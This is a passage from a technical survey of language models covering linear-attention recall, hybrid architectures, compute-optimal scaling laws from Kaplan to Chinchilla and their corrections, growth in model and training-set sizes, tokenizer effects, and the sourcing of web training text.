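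Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, compared four kinds of linear attention with softmax attention in models of about 340 million parameters. When a rare pair of tokens has already occurred in the same text, a model can predict the second token by looking up the first, as induction heads do. On these tokens, the loss of the linear models was 0.12 to 0.22 nats higher than that of the softmax model. On all other tokens, the difference was between −0.02 and 0.04 nats. The pairs made up only 1.7 percent of the text, so even the largest gap adds less than 0.004 nats to the average loss.

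The gap was wider, at 0.52 to 0.85 nats, when a rare token had first occurred at least 512 tokens earlier, after the same preceding token. In a copying test, the models read a 2,048-token passage and then predicted each token of its repetition. The softmax model was right 95.4 percent of the time and DeltaNet, a linear model, 56 percent. DeltaNet could guess about half of the tokens from the preceding words without having read the passage before, so reading it had helped very little.

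The size of the state does limit recall, because the keys overlap and retrieving one value brings back traces of others. In small models trained on random pairs of tokens, the number of pairs recalled grew in proportion to the size of the state, at about one pair for every 32 numbers, while adding parameters elsewhere made little difference. But ordinary training leaves much of this capacity unused. A single DeltaNet layer trained only for recall retrieved 3,442 of 4,096 pairs, and the full DeltaNet model copied 4,096 tokens with 99.8 percent accuracy after training on copying.

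That specialized training made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text. A milder method repeated some sentences in the training text and gave more weight to tokens that benefit from distant context. With it, the model matched a normally trained softmax model on distant repeated pairs, but its perplexity rose by about 2 points. Much of the weakness at these text lengths thus comes from what the models learn, though a state of fixed size still can't hold everything in a long enough text.

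### Hybrid models

Hybrid models, such as Kimi K3, keep a few full-attention layers among the linear ones. *When to Think Fast and Slow?* (2026) reviews earlier studies, which found that one full-attention layer for every three to six linear layers is enough to match a transformer's recall. With three linear layers for each full-attention layer, the cache is about a quarter the size it would be if every layer used full attention. The cache still grows with the text, and the full-attention layers still compute n² scores.

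Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, tested what each kind of layer contributes. They ran two hybrids, Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B, on a text, then deleted either the key-value cache or the recurrent state before asking a question. The models kept 64 to 98 percent of their accuracy at looking up an item in a short list or dictionary when they had only the cache, but their accuracy fell to zero when they had only the recurrent state.

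The pattern reversed for instructions about which language to answer in. The models kept 70 to 80 percent of their accuracy with only the recurrent state, and about 1 percent with only the cache. When told to answer only in French, a model with only the cache replied in English to a greeting, yet it could correctly name French as the requested language. With only the recurrent state, models also tended to report wrongly that "sleep" had been in a list that contained "bed", "pillow" and "dream".

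Deleting half of a model's memory could itself cause failures, so Afendulev and colleagues also combined the cache from one text with the recurrent state from another. In at least 99 percent of cases, the answer contained the fact from the first text in the language requested by the second. The zero for recurrent layers applies only to these hybrids, since purely linear models do recall some details. When a model has attention layers, training seems to leave exact lookup to them. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) found that the linear layers still take part in lookup by building the queries that the attention layers use.

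### When does a model stop being a transformer?

Researchers use the name "transformer" loosely. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) proves that a linear attention layer is a kind of recurrent layer, but still calls a network that mixes such layers with full attention a "hybrid Transformer". The general layout doesn't settle whether a model is a transformer, because linear models often have the same residual connections and feed-forward layers. Softmax attention doesn't settle it either, because a network with local windows in every layer uses softmax attention but has a memory as limited as a recurrent network's.

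A more useful test is whether the model's memory grows with the text and lets it look up separate parts of what came before. A pure Mamba model fails this test. DeepSeek-V4 passes, although it can retrieve text older than 128 tokens only in compressed blocks, and its developers manage the local window's cache as if it were the state of a state-space model. Hybrids pass because they have a few full-attention layers. *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) is about turning a trained transformer into a hybrid by replacing some of its attention layers. By this test, such a model is still a transformer as long as it has at least one layer that can reach the whole text.

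## Scaling laws: how prediction error falls with size, data and compute

A language model's loss falls predictably as developers add parameters and training text, whatever kind of attention the model uses. A scaling law is a formula fitted to this pattern. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) describes the pattern as a power law, which appears as a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. Developers can usually afford a very large training run only once, so they fit the formula to many small runs and use it to decide how to divide the large run's compute between model size and data.

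The constants in such a formula depend on the text and the vocabulary, so their values have no fundamental meaning. Kaplan and colleagues made this point about their own constants in 2020.

### The formula and its three terms

The best-known version comes from a DeepMind study by Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

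L is the loss in nats per token, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other five quantities are constants estimated from training runs.

- E is the loss of an ideal predictor, or the entropy of the text. More parameters or data cannot reduce it.
- A / N^α is the further loss of a network with only N parameters, even if its training were perfect.
- B / D^β is the loss added by training on a limited amount of text for a limited number of steps.

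Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. With these values, doubling the number of model parameters reduces the second term by 21 percent, and doubling the training data reduces the third by 18 percent.

Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, has 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Its predicted loss is

1.69 + 0.05 + 0.25 = 1.99

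About five-sixths of Gopher's predicted loss above the floor comes from the data term. Doubling Gopher's parameters would lower its predicted loss by 0.011 nats, while doubling its data would lower it by 0.044. Either change would double the training compute, so more data would have been the better use of the extra compute. A model is compute-optimal when no other combination of size and data would give a lower loss for the same compute.

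### Why training compute is about 6ND

The total compute C for a training run is roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D

In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOPs. Backpropagation adds about 4 more, because it computes slopes for each layer's inputs as well as for its parameters. Training therefore takes about 6 FLOPs per parameter per token. This estimate leaves out the attention scores, so it works best when texts are short compared with the model's width. Hoffmann and colleagues counted every operation for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and their totals were between 0.99 and 1.10 times the estimate.

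In a mixture of experts, N has to be the number of active parameters. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), a report from the small AI company Magic, applies the rule this way to the larger DeepSeek-V4 model and gets 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOPs from 48.9 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens.

The rule counts arithmetic operations, not money or time. Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, calls this count "logical compute" and argues that scaling laws carry over from one generation of hardware to the next because the count leaves out such practical details. Two developers with the same C may therefore pay very different amounts.

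### The 2020 advice: spend mostly on size

Kaplan and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. When neither data nor compute was the limit, the loss was proportional to N^(−0.076), where N is the number of parameters, so doubling the parameters lowered the loss by about 5 percent. When data was the limit, the loss was proportional to D^(−0.095), where D is the number of training tokens. These exponents are much smaller than Hoffmann and colleagues' α and β, partly because the formulas describe the whole loss, with no separate term for the part that no model can remove. Kaplan and colleagues expected the curves to flatten eventually but saw no sign of this in the range they tested.

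"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" found that large models learn more from each token than small ones. For a fixed compute budget, the best strategy was to train a very large model and stop well before its loss leveled off. As compute C increased, the best model size grew as C^0.73 and the amount of training data as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, a developer would make the model 5.4 times larger and use only 1.9 times as much text.

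The largest models of the next two years fit this advice. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, or 1.7 tokens per parameter. Training it took 3.15 × 10²³ FLOPs by the 6ND rule. Megatron-Turing NLG has three times as many parameters as GPT-3 but trained on slightly less text, 270 billion tokens.

### Chinchilla: a smaller model with more data

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, of 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best division in three ways:

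1. They trained each model size for four different lengths of time. For each of 1,500 amounts of compute, they then picked the run with the lowest loss.
2. They fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes with each. A model that was too small or too large for its budget had a higher loss, so each budget gave a valley-shaped curve with the best size at the bottom.
3. They fitted the formula for L(N, D) to the final losses of all these runs and calculated the best division from it.

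The table gives the exponents for the best model size and amount of data, and each method's estimate of the best number of tokens for a model with 67 billion parameters.

| Method | Size grows as | Data grows as | Tokens for 67 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss among runs | C^0.50 | C^0.50 | 1.5 trillion |
| Fixed budgets | C^0.49 | C^0.51 | 1.7 trillion |
| Formula | C^0.46 | C^0.54 | 4.1 trillion |
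| Kaplan and colleagues | C^0.73 | C^0.27 | |

All three methods give similar growth rates for model size and training data. With ten times the compute, each should be about 3.2 times as large. The usual rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter comes from the first two methods.

Gopher's budget would have suited a model of 40 to 70 billion parameters, according to these estimates. DeepMind tested this with Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The 6ND rule gives these budgets:

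- Gopher: 6 × 280 billion × 300 billion = 5.0 × 10²³ FLOPs
- Chinchilla: 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion = 5.9 × 10²³ FLOPs

Hoffmann and colleagues treat the two models' training compute as equal, though by this count Chinchilla used 17 percent more. Chinchilla's predicted loss is 1.94, 0.06 lower than Gopher's. In testing, it had a lower loss on every part of a large collection of texts. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6 percent against Gopher's 60.0, doing better in 51 subjects and worse in four. It was also a quarter of Gopher's size, so it took less compute to run.

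The comparison wasn't perfectly controlled, because Chinchilla also used a better training algorithm, a slightly different vocabulary and more precise stored parameters. Its training text was four times as large and so more likely to include some of the test texts, which is why Hoffmann and colleagues put more weight on the exam questions. A smaller experiment supports the main conclusion more directly. For a budget of 10²¹ FLOPs, the best model size is 4.68 billion parameters according to Kaplan and colleagues' formula and 2.86 billion according to Hoffmann and colleagues' first method. DeepMind trained two models with the same proportions, one close to each size, and the smaller one reached the lower loss.

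### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, the size of each training step. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run, and much of the improvement in loss comes near the end. Kaplan and colleagues planned the same number of steps for all models and measured losses partway through. A model that had seen few tokens still had a high learning rate, so its loss was higher than it would have been in a short run that lowered the rate by its end. This would make small budgets seem to favor small models trained for longer, so the best size would appear to grow too quickly as the budget rises.

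The 2020 models were also small, many with fewer than 100 million parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the line relating the best model size to compute bends slightly, so extrapolating from very small models overestimates the best size for large compute budgets. They suspected their own estimates of the best size might still be too high.

Another difference is that Kaplan and colleagues left embeddings out of N, which matters most for small models. From the smallest GPT-3 model to the largest, the parameter count grows by a factor of 1,400 with embeddings and about 2,050 without them.

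In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian and colleagues reproduced the 2020 result and then changed the method step by step until it agreed with Chinchilla's. They had to count the computation in the output layer, shorten the warmup (the opening phase in which the learning rate rises) and tune the training settings for each model size. Contrary to DeepMind's explanation, matching the learning-rate schedule to the length of the run was not essential. Kaplan and colleagues' warmup was too long for small models. It lasted 3,000 steps of about 524,000 tokens, or 1.6 billion tokens in total. By the rule of 20, a model with 50 million parameters should train on 1 billion tokens, so its whole run would have fit inside the warmup.

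### The error in Chinchilla's own formula

For a model with 67 billion parameters, the formula gave more than twice as much training data as the other two methods, and the gap widens with model size. For a trillion parameters, it gives 94 trillion tokens, compared with 21 trillion from the first method. The formula's reported uncertainty was also implausibly small, with a range of only 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent of model size.

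Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the data from one of the graphs in DeepMind's paper and refitted the formula. They obtained E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. For Gopher's compute budget, these values give an optimum of about 72 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, where the original formula gave 40 billion and 2.4 trillion. The correction brings the formula into line with the other two methods and with the model DeepMind built.

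It also shows how uncertain the floor, E, is. The estimate of E rose by 0.13 nats, about twice the difference in loss that the original formula predicted between Gopher and Chinchilla. Nobody can measure E directly, because it is the loss extrapolated to infinite model size and data. A formula can be accurate near the models it was fitted to and still estimate the entropy of text poorly.

### Why developers now train far past 20 tokens per parameter

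Compute-optimal training minimizes the cost of training alone. Running a model takes about 2N FLOPs for each token it reads or writes, so a smaller model saves compute every time someone uses it. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, add the two costs:

total compute = 6 × N × (training tokens) + 2 × N × (tokens in use)

They then look for the smallest total compute, for training and use combined, that reaches a given loss. In one example, a developer plans a model with 13 billion parameters and expects it to process 2 trillion tokens in use, which would take 5.2 × 10²² FLOPs. A model with 7 billion parameters would need 2.8 × 10²². The smaller model has to train longer to match the larger one's loss, which adds about 0.7 × 10²² FLOPs, but the total is still 17 percent lower. The calculation uses Chinchilla's original constants, so the figure would change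 with the corrected ones, but heavier use would still favor a smaller model.

For a fixed compute budget, loss rises slowly at first as model size moves away from the optimum. With the corrected constants and Gopher's budget, halving the optimal model size and doubling the data raises the predicted loss by only 0.005 nats. Using a quarter of the optimal size and four times the data raises it by 0.02 nats.

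Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models to test whether loss keeps falling far beyond 20 tokens per parameter. They trained the smallest models, with 150 million parameters, on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, and the larger ones, with up to 6 billion parameters, on no more than 1,000. The loss never stopped falling, but it fell more slowly than predicted by a formula fitted only to runs with at most 100 tokens per parameter. Formulas fitted to the usual, shorter runs therefore overestimate the benefit of very long training.

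The larger DeepSeek-V4 model trained on about 675 tokens per active parameter. Snowball, a model from the open development project Marin, has 2 billion active parameters and trained on 10 trillion tokens, or 5,000 per active parameter. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) reports that Snowball beat Marin's earlier 32-billion-parameter model on the earlier model's own set of tests, using a tenth of the training compute. Improvements in design and data probably contributed to this result too.

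These ratios are hard to interpret because the rule of 20 tokens per parameter comes from dense models. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model trained on only 21 tokens per parameter if all 1.6 trillion parameters are counted. Neither the total nor the active parameter count makes a mixture of experts equivalent to a dense model, so the active count is clearly connected only to the compute needed to run the model.

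### Forecasts registered in advance

Predicting a training run's results in advance is much harder than fitting a curve to finished runs. Open Athena, the nonprofit that runs Marin, publishes its forecasts before large training runs, so it can't adjust them afterward.

Marin's *About Delphi* describes the most accurate of these. The largest Delphi model has 25 billion parameters and was trained on 628 billion tokens with about 10²³ FLOPs. Its final loss came within 0.2 percent of a forecast based on runs that used 300 times less compute. Delphi was a favorable case because all its models were dense and followed one recipe, and the largest was close to the compute-optimal size for its budget. Hall (2026) reports in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that Marin's first large mixture-of-experts model, with 129 billion parameters, came within 1 percent of its forecast. Dial (2026) reports in *Architecture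 Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* that Snowball did too, despite its very long training.

A 1 percent error in predicted loss corresponds to a large difference in compute, because most of the loss is the floor, which is the same for every model. At Chinchilla's loss, a further reduction of 1 percent would take roughly 1.7 to 2.1 times the compute, depending on whether one uses the original or the corrected constants. A reduction of 0.2 percent would take 11 to 15 percent more compute. The Delphi forecast was therefore precise enough to plan a compute budget with, but an error of 1 percent could hide the effect of nearly doubling that budget.

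Marin's latest model has 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active. Its pretraining on 18 trillion tokens finished on November 5, 2026, and took 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs by the 6ND rule, about 25 times as much as Delphi. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) reports that the forecast of the model's performance was based on runs 300 times smaller. About two weeks into training, Hall wrote that the run was matching predictions. But the developers planned to keep improving the model during the run and called the forecast a lower bound on its performance. The forecast is therefore a weaker test of the scaling law than Delphi's, because a better result than forecast could come from those improvements.

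### Why the curves might be power laws

Hoffmann and colleagues based the form of their equation partly on earlier mathematical results. For simple two-layer networks, the error from limited size should fall as 1/N^(1/2), and the error from a limited number of gradient descent steps should fall no faster than 1/D^(1/2). These results make power laws plausible, but the measured exponents are closer to 1/3 than to 1/2.

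*A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) offers another explanation, based on the data. It treats examples as points in a space of d dimensions, where a network has to estimate the values between points. Halving the distance between neighbors takes 2^d times as many points. The error therefore falls as a power of model size or data, and falls more slowly when d is large.

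Michaud and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suppose instead that predicting text requires a huge number of separate facts and skills, and that networks learn the most common ones first. If the frequency of the k-th most common skill is proportional to 1/k^(1+α), then after a network learns the first n skills, the combined frequency of the rest is proportional to about 1/n^α. The average loss then follows a smooth power law even if the network learns each skill suddenly.

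A newer account, by Liu, in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, puts the cause inside the network and in the training process. It has three parts:

- **Width.** A network has to represent far more features than its vectors have entries, so the vectors for different features overlap. This is called superposition. The average squared overlap of random directions in m dimensions is 1/m, and the part of the loss caused by this interference also falls as 1/m.
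- **Depth.** Many layers do similar work, and the network in effect averages their results. This part of the loss is inversely proportional to the number of layers.
- **Training time.** When a few tokens have nearly all the probability, the loss approaches its final value slowly, in proportion to 1/t^(1/3) after t steps.

These laws give exponents close to the fitted ones. A model with L layers of width d has about 12 × L × d² parameters, so if depth and width grow in proportion, the number of parameters N grows as the cube of the width. A loss that falls as 1/width therefore falls as 1/N^(1/3), which gives an α of 1/3, close to the Chinchilla estimates of 0.34 and 0.35. With a fixed number of tokens per step, the law for training time gives a β of 1/3, between the original estimate of 0.28 and the corrected 0.37.

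But when Sardana and colleagues fitted the same formula to all their models, they obtained an α of 0.18 and a β of 0.24. If the data determine the exponents, we should expect such differences between collections of text. The differences are harder to explain if the exponents come from the geometry of the network. However, they may result from the fit itself, because the formula described the 150-million-parameter models poorly.

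In Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments on other text, the best model size grew as C^0.50 for web pages and C^0.53 for computer code. These numbers depend only on the ratio of α to β, so they don't show whether both exponents changed by the same factor. A better test of whether the exponents depend on the kind of text would measure α and β separately on several kinds, with the same network design.

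### What a fitted curve cannot guarantee

Kaplan and colleagues found smooth trends over more than six orders of magnitude, but their advice on model size was wrong. A formula can closely fit a set of training runs even if those runs didn't use the best settings or the trend doesn't continue beyond them.

The constants can change a lot depending on which training runs are used to fit them. Sardana and colleagues estimated the floor E at 0.17 nats when they used only their runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter, and at 1.45 nats when they used all their runs.

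A new training recipe can shift the whole scaling curve. Magic reports that its current recipe matches the larger DeepSeek-V4 model's loss on private code with about a fiftieth of the compute. It measures loss in bits per byte, which allows comparisons between models with different vocabularies. Increasing compute 14-fold lowered this loss from 0.222 to 0.202, and a further tenfold increase, for Magic's largest run, lowered it to 0.194. The smaller gain may mean that the model is approaching a floor or that the recipe works less well at that size, but there are too few data points to tell which.

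Forecasts also assume that training stays stable, which a smooth curve from shorter runs or lower learning rates does not guarantee. In tests before the 535-billion-parameter run, Dial's team found that the loss diverged in very long training unless it included a penalty on large output scores. Raising the learning rate of the embeddings by 20 percent produced growing spikes in the gradient, although training had looked fine at the original rate.

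Average error can hide differences between kinds of text. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) uses 255 transformers to fit separate curves for different varieties of English and other kinds of text. Separate curves show whether a gap was there from the start or comes from different rates of improvement. If one variety improves faster than another, the gap between them changes with scale even if the average follows a perfect power law.

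The usual formula also assumes fresh text, and repeated text follows a different curve. A forecast of loss does not translate directly into test scores. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* points out that a score on multiple-choice questions also depends on how much probability the model gives to each wrong option.

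## How large models and their training sets have become

The base version of the 2017 transformer had 65 million parameters and was trained on about 5 billion tokens. By 2025, the Chinese company Alibaba had trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens, about 7,000 times as many. In 2026 another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 43,000 times as many as the 2017 model. But Kimi K3 is a mixture of experts and uses only 104 billion parameters for each token, fewer than GPT-3 used in 2020.

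The number of training tokens is the number of training steps multiplied by the number of texts in each step's batch and the length of each text in tokens. Text that the model reads twice counts twice. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes two Japanese models that took 3 million and 1.5 million steps in their first phase of training. Both read 6.3 trillion tokens in that phase, because the second model's batches were twice as large.

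Most figures in the table below come from the developers. The newer reports include *Kimi K2* (2025) and *Kimi K3* (2026) from Moonshot AI, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), *K2-Horizon* (2026) from a university in Abu Dhabi, and *Motif 3* (2026) from the South Korean company Motif Technologies. For MAI-Base-1 and K2-Horizon, the token counts include mid-training, a shorter stage of next-token prediction on more carefully chosen text.

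The token counts for two older entries, BERT and GPT-2, are less certain. Devlin and colleagues reported that BERT made about 40 passes over 3.3 billion words, or roughly 130 billion tokens, but most training steps used shorter texts than this calculation assumes. OpenAI did not publish a token count for GPT-2, but the research group Epoch AI estimates that training it took 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOPs, which corresponds to about 210 billion tokens by the 6ND rule.

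| Year | Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Transformer, base | 65 million | 65 million | 5 billion | 77 |
| 2018 | BERT, large | 340 million | 340 million | At most 130 billion | At most 380 |
| 2019 | GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 210 billion (estimate) | 140 (estimate) |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
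| 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 |
| 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 400 |
| 2025 | Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 1,640 |
| 2025 | Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 480 |
| 2026 | Trinity Large | 400 billion | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 1,310 |
| 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2,460 |
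| 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 670 |
| 2026 | MAI-Base-1 | 962 billion | 34.7 billion | 33.6 trillion | 970 |
| 2026 | Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | Not disclosed at launch | Unknown |
| 2026 | Motif 3 | 314 billion | 13.2 billion | 12.5 trillion | 950 |
| 2026 | K2-Horizon, largest | 379 billion | 23.6 billion | 17 trillion | 720 |
| 2026 | Marin 535B | 535 billion | 23 billion | 18 trillion | 780 |

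### Size first, then data, then sparse models

Until 2020, models grew much faster than their training sets. GPT-3 had 2,700 times as many parameters as the 2017 transformer but was trained on only 60 times as many tokens, so the number of tokens per parameter fell from 77 to 1.7.

Growth shifted to training data after Chinchilla in 2022. Meta's Llama models show this clearly because one line of them stayed almost the same size. According to Epoch AI's data, the 65-billion-parameter model of February 2023 was trained on 1.3 trillion tokens, the 70-billion-parameter model of July 2023 on 2 trillion, and the 70-billion-parameter model of April 2024 on 15 trillion. That raised tokens per parameter from 20 to 214 in 14 months. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 2.3 times as many parameters as GPT-3 and was trained on 52 times as many tokens.

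Since the end of 2024, most of the largest disclosed models have been sparse mixtures of experts. DeepSeek-V3 has 1.7 times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B but uses 5.5 percent of them for each token. By the 6ND rule, its training took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, less than a tenth of Llama's 3.8 × 10²⁵. The sparse models with about a trillion parameters or more use between 3 and 4 percent of them for each token.

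Total parameters therefore overstate how much training has grown. Among the later models in the table with a known token count, DeepSeek-V4-Pro used the most compute, but only about a quarter as much as Llama 3.1 405B. Moonshot's developers see the lack of growth in pretraining as a problem. As *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* summarizes their argument, open developers had put most of their effort into post-training and computation during use, and most open models had stayed near a trillion parameters. Moonshot's developers expected such models to become more alike and fall further behind the best closed ones.

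Kimi K3 has 3.3 times as many active parameters as Kimi K2. *Kimi K3* also reports that changes in design, data and training made scaling about 2.5 times as efficient. Comparing the two models by size alone would leave out this gain in efficiency.

### How fast training sets have grown

Epoch AI estimates that the training sets of language models grow by a factor of 3.7 a year, doubling about every six months. The estimate is undated, but the newest models in its data are from August 2025.

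Disclosed models have not kept up with this rate since then. Starting from Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens in April 2025, the rate would give about 130 trillion a year later, but no 2026 model with a known count reached 36 trillion. Some of the developers have modest budgets, but Microsoft does not. Growth in training text seems to have slowed or stopped among developers who publish their numbers. Closed developers may have kept increasing the amount they use.

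### Words, tokens and repeated text

Epoch AI says the largest training sets contain "tens of trillions of words", while developers count tokens. A common rule of thumb for English is 0.75 words per token, so 36 trillion tokens of English would be about 27 trillion words. The rule doesn't apply to computer code, or to languages such as Chinese that put no spaces between words.

The size of a training set also differs from the amount of text a model processes in training. Epoch AI lists 370 billion "datapoints" for GPT-3, although the model trained on 300 billion tokens. Epoch probably counted the whole collection in words, since OpenAI had collected about 500 billion tokens, or roughly 370 billion words at 0.75 words per token. GPT-3 went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but covered less than half of the filtered web text. BERT's 130 billion tokens came from repeated passes over only 3.3 billion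 words. Two models can therefore have similar token counts even if one trained on far more distinct text.

### The same text in different tokenizers

A tokenizer is the program that splits text into tokens, and different tokenizers produce different numbers of tokens from the same text. Motif's can treat frequent word sequences such as "of the" as one token. *Motif 3* compares tokenizers by the average number of bytes per token, where an English letter takes one byte. On English Wikipedia, Motif's tokenizer averages 5.68 bytes per token and DeepSeek-V4's 4.73. English text that makes 12.5 trillion tokens with the first would make

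12.5 trillion × 5.68 / 4.73 = 15.0 trillion

with the second. The table gives the results for other kinds of text, supposing each time that all of Motif 3's training text were of that kind.

| Kind of text | Motif tokenizer | DeepSeek-V4 tokenizer | Qwen3.5 tokenizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 12.5 trillion | 15.0 trillion | 15.7 trillion |
| Korean | 12.5 trillion | 19.9 trillion | 16.5 trillion |
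| Mathematics | 12.5 trillion | 14.7 trillion | 16.1 trillion |
| Code | 12.5 trillion | 13.4 trillion | 13.8 trillion |
| Chinese | 12.5 trillion | 10.4 trillion | 10.6 trillion |

Motif's developers estimate that their training set of 12.5 trillion tokens would come to more than 15 trillion with any of the four other tokenizers they tested. They base this on samples of English, Korean and mathematics, and did not retokenize the full training set, which also contains a lot of code. With DeepSeek's tokenizer, the total would exceed 15 trillion only if there is enough Korean text to make up for the code and mathematics. The estimate is convincing in showing that the other tokenizers would produce more tokens, but less convincing that the total would exceed 15 trillion with all four.

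Sirovatka and colleagues tried the same kind of tokenizer for Trinity Large. The tokenizer needed about 29 percent fewer tokens for English, which would reduce 17 trillion tokens of English to 12 trillion. But models in small experiments performed no better with it, so the developers kept an ordinary tokenizer. A model trained on fewer tokens therefore did not necessarily learn from less text, or learn more from each passage.

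The same text can have different token counts even within one family of models. The smallest K2-Horizon model has a vocabulary of about 64,000 tokens, while the larger ones have about 251,000. A smaller vocabulary splits the same text into more tokens, so in one stage of training the developers used texts of 40,000 tokens for the smallest model instead of 32,000.

### Total or active parameters

For a mixture-of-experts model, the number of tokens per parameter depends mostly on whether one counts total or active parameters. *DeepSeek-V4* reports 33 trillion training tokens for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is about 21 per total parameter but about 670 per active parameter. The rule of 20 tokens per parameter comes from dense models and doesn't specify which count to use.

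Microsoft AI counts active parameters but uses a different optimum. Its researchers tested most design changes at 100 to 200 tokens per active parameter, which they describe as close to compute-optimal for their models. Their main training runs typically use 500 to 1,000, so that the finished model takes less compute to run. If the same optimum applied to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has a similar share of active parameters, it was trained on about three to seven times the optimal number of tokens.

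*K2-Horizon* suggests that a model's total parameter count matters for its ability. The paper compares a dense model with 32 billion parameters to a mixture of experts with 36 billion, 4.7 billion of them active, both trained on the same 22 trillion tokens. The sparse model matched the dense one or came within a few points of it on every benchmark. It behaved more like a dense model of its total size than like one with 4.7 billion parameters. However, the sparse model also had two improvements to its attention layers that the dense model lacked, so sparsity may not account for the whole result.

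Whether a developer includes embeddings matters too, mainly for small models. The model called K2-Horizon 3.7B has 5.06 billion parameters in total. Its name leaves out the input and output tables, which have one row of 2,560 numbers for each of 250,624 tokens:

2 × 250,624 × 2,560 ≈ 1.28 billion

Its 22 trillion training tokens therefore come to about 5,800 per parameter without these tables and 4,350 with them. In the largest K2-Horizon model, these tables add less than 1 percent to the parameter count.

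### What closed developers do not disclose

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the total parameters, active parameters or training tokens of their leading models. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, compares Kimi K3 with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on price, speed and test results, but gives parameter counts only for Chinese models. Kimi K3 produced 33 tokens a second and Claude Fable 5 produced 73, but speed is a poor guide to a model's size because it also depends on the hardware and the number of users sharing it.

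Outside estimates of a model's size depend heavily on how its training data is counted. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, had a training set of 4.9 trillion datapoints and used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOPs. If the datapoints are tokens that GPT-4 read once, the 6ND rule gives an estimate of about 710 billion active parameters. If they are words and GPT-4 read them twice, it processed about 13 trillion tokens, and the estimate falls to about 270 billion.

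Anyone can count a model's parameters once they are released, but the parameters don't show how much text the model was trained on. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 without stating its number of training tokens. Epoch AI lists 150 trillion datapoints for it, more than four times the largest token count in the table above. Epoch AI may have derived this figure from the estimated compute of 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, since dividing that by 6 and by the model's 5.1 billion active parameters gives 160 trillion tokens. If some of the compute went to post-training, there would be less pretraining text, so this entry is weak evidence for a training set of that size.

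One such estimate, for Kimi K3, was too low. Before Moonshot published the number of active parameters, *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* put it at 50 billion, but the actual number is 104 billion. Each token uses 16 of 896 experts, and 16/896 of 2.8 trillion is exactly 50 billion, so the estimate apparently treated every parameter as part of an expert that the router can select. A model also has parameters that every token uses, such as those in attention layers and shared experts. If the selectable experts are all the same size, the two published totals imply that Kimi K3 has about 56 billion of these, which is only 2 percent of all its parameters but more than half of the active ones.

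## Where trillions of words come from, and what happens when they run short

Most pretraining text comes from web pages that people wrote for other purposes. The nonprofit Common Crawl has archived a large part of the web since 2007 and gives anyone free access to its roughly 10 petabytes of data. Hall (2026), in *There is no posttraining data commons*, puts Common Crawl's share of GPT-3's training data at about 60 percent. The largest developers now run their own crawlers, but open projects still rely on Common Crawl and on public archives of code, scientific papers and books.

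Epoch AI estimates that Common Crawl contains hundreds of trillions of words before filtering, about ten times as many as the largest training sets. Much of this text is spam, repetition or page clutter, so developers have to decide what to keep and how many times to train the model on it.

### Extracting text from web pages

A crawler saves a page as HTML, the code that tells a browser how to display it. The article may be a small part of the file, surrounded by menus, advertisements and cookie notices. If the program that extracts the article drops a table or a formula, no later step can restore it.

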